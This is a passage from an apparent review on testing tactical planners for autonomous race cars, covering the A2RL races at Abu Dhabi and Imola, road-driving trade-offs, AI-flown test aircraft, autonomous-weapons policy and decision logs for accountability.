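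Laps driven alone show whether the motion planner and controller can use the available grip. In *Mission Performance*, Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2026) describe how Unimore, a racing team from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, automates this test on a full-size car. Their software divides the circuit into sectors and compares measurements from each one, such as wheel slip and distance from the planned path, with set limits (about 1 metre for distance). If the measurements stay below 90% of their limits, the car drives that sector harder on the next lap. If one exceeds its limit, the software undoes half of the last increase for that sector, so a slippery corner doesn't slow the car elsewhere.

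Solo laps provide a reference pace for later tests, though they don't test tactics. A car that is two seconds a lap faster will pass most opponents with almost any tactics, so a fair comparison of tactics requires cars of equal pace.

The next tests should use fixed opponents, which follow a set line and speed whatever the ego car does. These tests are repeatable, so if a pass becomes a crash after a software change, the change caused the crash. *End2Race* uses 720 such scenarios per track, combining 80 starting positions, three opponent lines and three opponent speeds. The speeds are 40%, 60% and 80% of the opponent's normal speed, because otherwise the ego car could not catch it. *IteraOptiRacing* (2025) counts how many of nine moving cars its planner can pass on a 51-metre track, with 100 random runs for each range of speeds.

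A planner that does well in these tests can find a path around a moving car and follow it. The tests cannot show what the planner does when its attack causes the opponent to close the gap. They also make a planner that predicts the opponent's motion before planning its own look better than it is, because its own actions can't make the prediction wrong.

Engineers should then freeze the planner and race it against opponents they did not use to design it. The drone policies of Geles and colleagues did much worse against copies of themselves than against their training partners. Some of the new opponents should use a different planning method, because a familiar opponent with only its settings changed still behaves in much the same way. This stage estimates how the planner will do against similar new opponents. Once engineers adjust the planner in response to the results, they need a new set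 of opponents to test it again.

These tests don't cover an opponent that learns. To test for that, engineers can train an opponent against the frozen planner and measure the planner's exploitability. In the version of the corner where covering a side makes passing there harder but not impossible, the chasing car's best mixture passes 35% of the time whatever the leading car does. A chasing car that always attacks the inside passes only 10% of the time once the leading car has learned the habit, so its exploitability is 25 percentage points. A chasing car that chooses a side by coin toss passes at least 30% of the time, so its exploitability is 5 points.

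Outside such small examples, the measured figure is only a lower bound, because a better-trained opponent might gain more. It can be far too low, as it was for the Go programs that resisted every attacker they had trained against and then lost to new ones.

### What to record besides the winner

Engineers should measure the collision rate per race or per attempted pass and record which car caused each collision. Overtaking rules are enough to assign fault in some cases. In simulation, engineers can also replay the last few seconds and replace one car's trajectory with one that obeys the rules. If the collision disappears only when they change the ego car's trajectory, the ego car caused it. If changing either trajectory prevents the collision, both cars could have avoided it, and fault depends on which one the rules required to do so.

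The share of correct guesses about the opponent's intent means little without the time of each guess. Recognising a defence is useless once the leading car has moved across, so the test should record the planner's belief at a fixed time before the move, perhaps one second. If the planner estimates the opponent's cost weights, its predictions should be tested on a reaction that was not used to estimate them, because very different weights can explain the same past motion.

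Beliefs also need to be calibrated. If the planner gives a 70% chance of a defence on many occasions, the leading car should defend on about 70% of them. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a defence, 0 otherwise), penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the planner is 90% sure of a defence 100 times and the leading car defends 70 times. Its score is

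$$0.7\times(0.9-1)^2 + 0.3\times(0.9-0)^2 = 0.25,$$

which is no better than answering 50% every time. Answering 70% would have scored 0.21, and lower is better. That answer would still be of limited use, since it doesn't distinguish the 70 defences from the other 30 cases.

Tests should measure solve times when the cars are close together, because an overall average hides these cases. A plan that arrives late should count as a failure even if it is a good one, since a car at 70 m/s covers 7 metres in a tenth of a second.

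### When a higher win rate means worse driving

A planner can win more races by taking more risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful planner and a bold one each race 100 times against the same opponents:

| Planner | Wins | Losses | Crashes | Win rate, all races | Win rate, races without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 48 | 2 | 50% | 51% |
| Bold | 56 | 24 | 20 | 56% | 70% |

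The bold planner wins six more races than the careful one but crashes in 18 more. Excluding crashed races from the win rate makes the bold planner look even better. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a crash $-C$, the careful planner averages $0.02 - 0.02C$ and the bold one $0.32 - 0.20C$. The bold planner therefore has the lower average if the penalty for a crash is more than about 1.7 times the penalty for a loss.

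A low collision rate doesn't show that a bold planner is safe if the opponents brake whenever the ego car cuts in. Some of the test opponents should refuse to give way, and the results should include how hard the others had to brake.

Li and colleagues report a 95.24% win rate and a 99.35% completion rate in simulated races, so their planner's high win rate did not come with frequent failures to finish. The planner generates many trajectories at random and scores them on a cost that includes a reward for staying close to rivals. It then discards those that leave the track or come too close to a rival's predicted trajectory, so it could be less safe against rivals that it predicts badly.

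### How many races are enough

Suppose a new planner really wins 55% of its races and the old one 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, engineers need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times 0.45 + 0.50\times 0.50)}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1560$$

independent races for each planner. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the result of a single race varies. If the two planners race each other, about 780 races are enough, because the engineers know that equal planners would each win half.

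With 100 races per planner, the chance of detecting the same difference is only about 11%, and the true gap would have to be around 20 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing crash rates takes even more races because crashes are rare: distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 races per planner.

These numbers assume that each race provides fresh evidence, and repeated races between the same few agents do not. Suppose engineers run the 1,560 races against ten opponents, 156 against each, and that the planner's true win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The identity of the opponent then accounts for about 5% of the variation in single-race results, and the races are worth only

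$$\frac{1560}{1 + (156-1)\times 0.05} \approx 178$$

independent ones for estimating the win rate against a new opponent. Even a million races against the same ten would be worth no more than 200. It would be far better to race 100 opponents 15 or 16 times each. Zheng and colleagues ran 4,000 races per comparison, but where both cars came from one collection of 20 policies, those races also count for fewer than 4,000.

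Racing both planners against the same opponents from the same starting positions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard opponent worsens both planners' results. The new planner's advantage may still not hold against other opponents. In a simulator without random disturbances, repeating a race between two fixed programs from the same start adds no information.

A fair baseline planner gets the same vehicle, sensor data, computing time and tuning effort as the new planner. If the baseline is slower, has less information or has been tuned for much less time, the difference in results will have little to do with tactics, even over thousands of races. Li and colleagues released their code, tracks and several rival planners, which helps because other researchers can improve the baselines before comparing new planners with them.

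Good results against one strong baseline don't show that a planner will do well against other opponents. The drone races of Pasumarti and colleagues showed that a planner can beat strong rivals and still fail against a weak one.

### Scaled cars and restricted full-size races

Real vehicles can mostly race freely only at small scale. *FSDP* (2025), a paper on overtaking, notes that full-size competitions restrict passing because of the cost, whereas F1TENTH, a competition for one-tenth-scale cars, does not. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) gives the same reason for choosing these cars, and its planner learned to overtake rivals on a real competition track. Engineers can use scaled cars to test whether a planner copes with real sensor noise and delays. Crashes are also cheap enough that engineers can measure how often they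 happen. But tests on small cars reveal little about cold racing tyres or aerodynamic grip at 250 km/h.

A full-size car can race a simulated opponent before it races a real one. One team has done this with a game planner based on iterated best response. The method tests the planner on real tyres without risking a second car, but the opponent is only as realistic as the program that controls it.

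Events with real, full-size cars have often removed the tactical choices. *DBF-MA* (2025) reports that the organisers of a four-car exhibition at the Indy Autonomous Challenge in January 2025 capped speeds and fixed which cars took the inside and outside lines. *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025) describes a head-to-head format in which two cars also drive on lines that never cross, and the planner decides only whether to follow or overtake. Such runs test perception, speed and timing, but not blocking or the choice of a side.

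The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), in which teams write software for identical driverless cars, leaves more decisions to the planner. Its first event, in April 2024, included attack-and-defend runs between two cars and a four-car final. Each attack-and-defend pair raced twice and swapped starting order to cancel the advantage of starting ahead, but two runs are far too few to rank the planners. *A2RL Vmax* (2026) collects sensor and vehicle data from the competition, so researchers can also test their forecasts against how real rivals moved.

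*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tests a learned racing agent on a full-size A2RL car to see how it drives near the limit of grip. The paper uses simulation for adversarial encounters because they can be repeated exactly there.

### How the Munich team overtakes

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the 2024 final. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's planner, which is much simpler than most in the research literature. It generates many possible trajectories, each 4 seconds long, and discards those that leave the track, break a speed limit or demand too much of the tyres. It scores the rest on six weighted penalties, including collision risk and closeness to other cars, and follows the one with the lowest total.

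The planner receives a single predicted trajectory for each opponent, based on the fastest line around the track. If an opponent is 40% of the way from that line to the edge, the prediction keeps it at 40% and scales its speed in the same way. If an opponent in front is far from the fastest line, as during a pass, the prediction keeps it at its current distance from the edge, as the race rules suggest. The ego car ignores cars behind it until they are close enough, and far enough to one side, to count as attacking. The team describes no game solver and no estimate of intent beyond these rules.

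Before going to the track, the team raced several copies of its software against one another in simulation. To save computing power, the simulator gave each copy the exact positions of the others. A more detailed version also simulated the sensors. On the real car, the team first tested traction control and anti-lock brakes, then raised cornering speeds step by step. Tests with other teams began with passes on separate lines at gradually higher speeds, then moved on to passes on the same line.

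This preparation did not prevent a crash in the attack-and-defend event. The TUM car's software predicted that the opponent would head for the inside of a corner and planned to follow, but the opponent braked early and the cars collided. The simulations may have missed this problem because the simulated opponents ran copies of the same software and so braked where it predicted. Before the final, the team simulated many more overtaking situations with different settings. In the final, the car started third, closed on the leaders and took the winning position on the inside of turn 5. A map of grip around the track and a model of tyre temperature let it drive faster than its rivals on cold tyres, which created the chance to pass.

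Johannes Betz, who helps lead the team, gave a newer account in a June 2026 talk, which the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 published in translation as *慕尼黑工大Johannes Betz 教授：时速300公里的自动驾驶超车*. He showed a side-by-side pass at the same corner, on a circuit where the car reaches about 250 km/h on the back straight. Betz said the planner still samples trajectories but now uses game theory for interaction with other cars, though he gave no details of the game. He also co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues, whose planner combines sampling with iterated best response but has raced only in simulation.

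According to Betz, the pass works nine times in ten, and the tenth attempt would probably end in a crash. If that figure comes from only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate is 90%, a car that tries ten such passes has about a 65% chance of failing at least once.

### The five-car race at Imola

On 5 September 2026, five driverless cars raced over 12 laps at Imola in Italy, in the league's first race outside Abu Dhabi. Kinetiz, a joint team from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, beat Constructor Racing of Germany by 10.963 seconds. Theirs were the only two cars still running at the end.

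The league's own release, carried by City AM (2026), describes what happened to the other three. TUM, the champion of both previous seasons, returned to the pits with a technical problem on the formation lap. Unimore led from pole position and set the fastest lap of the race, 1 minute 40 seconds, before its car stopped suddenly with a technical problem. PoliMOVE, the team of Milan's Politecnico, had been following within a second and had reached the race's top speed of 252.3 km/h. Its car ran into the back of Unimore's, and both were out. The league still classified PoliMOVE third and Unimore fourth, and some news reports say PoliMOVE "finished third", including *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* (Al Zaabi, 2026).

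A Portuguese motoring blog gives a more specific explanation but names no source for it. According to Martins (2026), in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros*, Unimore's car lost its lidar and radar data, could no longer determine its position accurately and made a safety stop, braking at about 1 g. PoliMOVE's car, 1.5 seconds behind, detected the obstacle and began to swerve, but had too little time and room to avoid it.

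That is surprising if the 1.5-second gap is right. When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision as long as it starts braking before it reaches the point where the other started, so this gap gives it 1.5 seconds to react. Hoffmann and colleagues also recorded about 2 g on a similar car, twice the deceleration Martins gives for Unimore. But the crash happened at the Rivazza corners, where a turning car has less grip left for braking and may see a stopped car late. If the league's figure of less than a second is right, the car also had less time to react. Neither account gives the time when PoliMOVE's car began to brake, so the cause could be late detection, a slow decision or a lack of grip.

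The usual overtaking rules make the following car responsible for a rear-end collision, but this one started with a fault in the leading car. No estimate of Unimore's intent could have predicted the stop, because the car stopped after a failure, not for a tactical reason. As in TUM's 2024 crash, the car ahead slowed unexpectedly. A safe following distance or a filter that allows for hard braking protects against this, whatever the planner predicts about its rival.

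The result is also weak evidence about tactics, because one race with two finishers can show that a system is reliable enough to last 12 laps but can't rank five planners. The winner qualified fourth and the runner-up fifth, and all three cars that started ahead of them dropped out. In NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026), an engineer from the winning team credits the win to a stable version of its software and says the next goal is to become the fastest.

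None of these accounts attributes a pass or a defence at Imola to game theory or inferred intent. Kinetiz's partners list prediction and planning as parts of their software but don't name a method. Lambertini and colleagues say that Unimore's planner and controller solve optimisation problems, but leave the details to a later paper. Betz's description of TUM's planner is the only clear mention of game theory among these teams, but TUM's car did not start the race. Prignoli's team left its game planner out of the full-size car it raced in the Indy Autonomous Challenge. Teams may use more game theory than they publish, since a rival could learn from the details.

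### How close the cars are to human pace

Driverless cars have nearly caught up with some professional drivers over a single lap. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a review, reports that the best cars in 2024 were 10 seconds behind the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat. League figures reported by NTU Singapore put the gap to a professional at 1.58 seconds per lap in 2025. They also show that the fastest autonomous lap in testing at Imola was within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark by Juju Noda, who races the human-driven version of the car. *It’s silver for Constructor!* (2026), from the runner-up's university, Constructor University, also puts the gap at under one second.

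The trend is clear, but the comparisons involve different circuits and drivers, so the last 0.7 seconds of improvement may be partly due to the choice of benchmark. The comparisons also use laps without traffic. Unimore's best lap in the Imola race was nearly three seconds slower than its qualifying lap of 1 minute 37.314 seconds.

Betz's team has also tested a system called APEX, which adjusts its line from lap to lap as a human driver would, instead of following a single optimal line. According to 雷峰网, it beat a Mercedes test driver by 2.6 seconds and a former touring-car racer by 1 second, but was about 1.5 seconds a lap slower than the Formula 1 driver George Russell.

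Betz said that nobody had yet shown a driverless car to be faster than people in real high-speed racing against other cars. He credited Davide Scaramuzza's robotics group with showing that drones can fly faster than human pilots. Speed does not make a drone safe among rivals, though, and even the league-trained policy of Geles and colleagues was far from crash-free when racing copies of itself.

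## Use on public roads and in air combat

A race car gains when its rival loses ground, but drivers on a public road usually just want room from each other. Two drivers at a merge may both want to go first, but both would rather wait a few seconds than collide. Lin and Tian point out that racing therefore has a different objective from driving on highways, roundabouts or junctions without traffic lights. They say a racing planner needs deception and dominance, among other things.

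On public roads, a planner still needs to allow for other drivers' reactions. A car joining a highway must judge whether another driver will let it in before the ramp ends. At a junction without lights, drivers show their intent by creeping forward or hesitating. In the simulated seven-car merge described earlier, expecting the other cars to react prevented most collisions, even when the planner guessed their aims badly.

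Lin and Tian introduce the subject with an example of a car deciding whether to yield or accelerate as another car merges. If the other car merges early, yielding scores 2 and accelerating scores 1. If it merges late, yielding scores 5 and accelerating scores 3. Yielding is better in both cases, so the first car doesn't need to predict what the other will do. They note that choices in real traffic are rarely this easy.

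### Treating other drivers as rivals

An unprotected turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a signal that holds the traffic back, is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a driverless car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lanes. The oncoming cars travel at 15 m/s and arrive at random, one every 2 seconds on average. The gap the car needs depends on what it assumes about the next oncoming driver:

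| Assumed behaviour of the oncoming driver | Gap needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 3 m/s² to close the gap | 84 m (5.6 s) | 25 s |
| Keeps the same speed | 60 m (4.0 s) | 9 s |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² after 1 second | 51 m (3.4 s) | 6 s |

A planner that treats the other driver as an adversary waits nearly three times as long as one that assumes the driver will hold a constant speed. If the traffic never leaves a gap of 5.6 seconds, the adversarial planner never turns, which roboticists call freezing. Freezing results from using a worst-case model when the worst case is something that almost no driver would do.

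A planner that expects drivers to yield would accept a gap of 3.5 seconds. If the oncoming driver was looking at a phone and didn't brake, that car would arrive half a second before the turning car was clear. The assumption is even more dangerous when both sides make it, as the collisions in Engle and colleagues' simulations showed.

The middle assumption is a sensible basis for the turn, because it allows for inattention but not malice. The car could also creep forward and watch for a reaction, if it can still stop short of the oncoming lanes. If the oncoming driver slows, the car can use a smaller gap.

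Racing objectives can also make a car needlessly aggressive. Rowold and colleagues' final cost, $-s_i + c\,s_j$, rewards car $i$ for holding car $j$ back whenever $c$ is positive. Suppose a car on the highway could hold a merging car back by 10 metres by closing the gap in front of it, but would lose half a metre of its own progress. It would close the gap for any $c$ above 0.05. A road planner should set $c$ to zero or slightly below. At $c = -0.1$, the car would give up to a metre of its own progress to let the other gain 10.

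Randomising also suits racing better than public roads, because being predictable hurts a car defending a corner but helps everyone on the road. Lin and Tian recommend defensive mixed strategies for merging when the cars cannot communicate. Taken literally, this would be a mistake at the unprotected turn. Suppose that the turning car loses 5 seconds by waiting, the oncoming car loses 2 by slowing down, and a crash is as bad for each of them as losing 100,000 seconds. In the mixed equilibrium, the turning car goes 0.002% of the time and the oncoming car keeps its speed 0.005% of the time. Both cars therefore give way in nearly every encounter, losing 7 seconds between them, and still have a tiny chance of crashing. Under a rule that the turning car always waits, they lose 5 seconds in total, and under a rule that the oncoming car always slows, they lose 2.

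There is much less evidence from vehicles in everyday use than from simulation. Lin and Tian cite more than 900 documented incidents since 2021 involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The figure is given without the distance driven, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate, and it doesn't separate misjudged interactions from other failures. It therefore can't show whether cars on the road freeze too often or rely too much on others to yield.

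### AI pilots in test aircraft

Air combat has real adversaries, so more of the racing work should apply there than on public roads. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested machine-learning agents on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The agents first controlled its flight path in December 2022. In DARPA's earlier AlphaDogfight Trials, such agents had gone undefeated against a military pilot in simulation.

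*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights, during which the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

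Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to do so during the dogfights. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because even if none of the 21 flights had a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% of flights. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that dogfighting was a way to start testing autonomous systems in the air and not the end goal.

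The team also trained and tested the agents on rules covering the aircraft's flight limits, avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training, and keeping a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The team had to rely on testing because formal methods for verifying such agents did not yet exist. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop whether the AI had beaten the human pilot. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said a few months earlier that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat, but he gave no figures. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Kendall flew in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 while it pursued a crewed jet.

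*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in these flights the X-62A did not use real sensors, fly in contested conditions or face uncooperative opponents. The lack of uncooperative opponents matters most for tactics and intent, because a cooperative opponent has no reason to feint or hide its plan.

The Air Force has since addressed the first omission. In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 completed intercepts over eight flights. It does not give the number attempted, so the success rate cannot be calculated from these figures, and it does not mention whether the T-38 tried to escape. The Air Force did not disclose the flights until 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST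 Pod*).

*U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a parallel programme used an outside developer's agent to test rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that, in separate flights with a human at the controls, a safety filter on the X-62A completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

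In May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur, from the defence company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, where the aircraft are too far apart for their pilots to see each other. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that the opponent was a Gripen flown by a human and that Centaur's aircraft carried a safety pilot. It also reports that Centaur issued fire commands, but Saab (2025), which builds the Gripen, reports that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", which leaves the decision with the pilot.

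DARPA (2026) announced in July that it had flown standard F-16s fitted with a kit that lets an AI agent fly them. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. The announcement gives no engagement results, and the programme manager, James Valpiani, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI, and combat beyond visual range is the next step.

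The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have no cockpit, so nobody on board can take over. One of them, the YFQ-44A, completed the programme's first live-fire test in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's software had flown several of these aircraft together and carried out tactics beyond visual range. Another model, the YFQ-42A, then fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

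The safety record of the crewed test aircraft does not directly apply to these drones. A pilot in the X-62A can feel what the aircraft is doing and flip a switch, but a drone's supervisor depends on a data link and may be flying another aircraft at the same time.

### Rules on weapons and human judgement

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" allows arrangements ranging from a pilot who approves each shot to a commander who sets the area, time and kinds of target in advance.

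No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

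The convention has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can prevent an agreement. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could focus on its shortcomings. It gives diplomats a text to work on, but the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so the governments that resisted binding rules this time could do so again.

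Rules about the decision to fire may not cover the tactics that come before it. When Centaur flew the Gripen, it chose how to approach the other aircraft and when to alert the pilot. Even if the pilot makes the final decision, the machine has already determined the range, the angle and how long the pilot has to think. A rule that requires a person to approve each shot would be stronger if it also required that the person have enough time and information to refuse.

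### Whether to delegate tactics

Kendall argues for delegation because an AI can react faster than a pilot. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence forum in December 2023. He said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI needs a microsecond. A microsecond is optimistic for a planner that solves a game. The ones described earlier took between 0.8 milliseconds and more than a tenth of a second per update, and sensors and control surfaces add further delays. A trained policy can respond faster than such a planner, though, and at a separation of 1.1 seconds even a small advantage could decide the engagement.

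Speed is a better argument for delegating manoeuvres to AI than for delegating the decision to attack. Valpiani argues that at longer range, AI can instead help people manage the complexity of the fight. DARPA wants one pilot to command a team of uncrewed aircraft, which a pilot cannot do while steering each of them. An air force can also send an uncrewed aircraft into a fight without risking a pilot's life.

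The strongest objection is that human supervision may be mostly nominal in a close fight. Kendall accepted that people could supervise the AI, but said that anyone who tried to intervene would lose. If he is right, commanders have to exercise control earlier, when they decide where the aircraft may go and what it may attack.

Opponents can also search a learned policy for weaknesses, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo, especially if they capture or copy the software. Public accounts of the tests do not describe an opponent that had studied the AI and set out to deceive it, so they provide little evidence about this danger. Commanders might not learn of a weakness until they had lost several aircraft to it.

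Automated aircraft on opposing sides could also respond to each other faster than their commanders can follow. If each aircraft is programmed to treat a sharp turn towards it as the start of an attack, one evasive manoeuvre could set off a fight that neither government wanted. Requiring permission for some actions would reduce this risk but would also lose some of the speed that made it attractive to delegate decisions to the aircraft. The case for delegation is therefore strongest for evasion and collision avoidance, where delay is dangerous and a mistake is less likely to start a fight, and weakest for choosing whom to attack.

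### What a decision log would show

Nobody can punish a planner, so people must bear responsibility for a failure, such as the engineers who set the cost weights, the managers who approved the tests and the operator who sent the vehicle out. Some hope that readable tactics and intent estimates will make it possible to divide blame among them. Zheng and colleagues make a more modest claim for their driving styles, writing that the scheme provides an explanation for an agent's actions "depending on how these characterization functions are defined", meaning the formulas for aggressiveness and restraint.

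A useful log would record, with exact times, what the sensors detected, the probability the planner assigned to each intent, the options it compared, the score it gave each one, and the option it chose. It would also record every intervention by the safety filter and every human command. Such a log could show what caused the rear-end crash at Imola, which the published accounts do not establish.

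Suppose a driverless car merges in front of another car after estimating a 95% chance that the other driver will make room. The driver does not, and the cars collide. Investigators would check whether the sensors missed the other car's acceleration, and then whether the estimate was reasonable given the data. If both were sound, they would ask who decided that a 5% chance of refusal was acceptable when the car had no way to abandon the merge.

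A single crash cannot show that the planner was wrong to estimate a 95% chance that the other driver would yield, because even if the estimate is right, about one driver in 20 will refuse. Investigators would need the logs of many merges with the same estimate. If it is right, 1,000 of these merges should include about 50 refusals, most of them harmless because one of the cars brakes. If investigators found 150, the planner was overconfident, and its developer could have discovered this before the crash. Blame would then depend less on the planner's decision in that one merge than on whether anyone had checked the earlier ones.

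An intent estimate is also poor evidence against the other party. A log entry that classifies the other driver as aggressive records only the planner's inference, and different aims can produce the same movements. In air combat, a pilot who turned to avoid bad weather could appear in the log as an attacker.

### When the label is not the cause

A readable label can be accurate without explaining the action. In Zheng and colleagues' planner, two differently named tactics can load the same policy, so the car would drive the same way under either label. Neither label would explain why the car passed on the inside, because the motion planner chooses the side.

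The lower layer can also produce the tactic by itself. In the study of blocking described earlier, some of the blocking came from the controller's response to targets it could not reach. A log that recorded "block" would have described the result correctly but attributed it to the wrong layer. A safety filter can also make the car's motion differ from the logged tactic, for example by making the car brake when the log records an attack.

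Investigators can test a logged reason by replaying the recorded situation with one entry changed. In the merge, they could lower the estimated chance of yielding from 95% to 50%. If the planner then waits, the estimate affected the decision. If it still merges, perhaps because the ramp is ending and its cost function heavily penalizes stopping, the high estimate did not cause the merge, and investigators would then need to vary the penalty for stopping as well. A replay requires the exact software version and all the inputs, including any random numbers, not just the readable summary.

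A replay shows what would have changed the planner's choice, but people still have to decide who should have foreseen the problem. For a military aircraft, they would also need to know how long the operator had to respond and what the display showed. If the log shows that a pilot approved a shot half a second after the cue, people can blame that pilot, but the approval is weak evidence that the pilot had real control. Outsiders cannot judge any of this if the log stays secret, and the Air Force took more than three months to disclose even a successful series of test flights.
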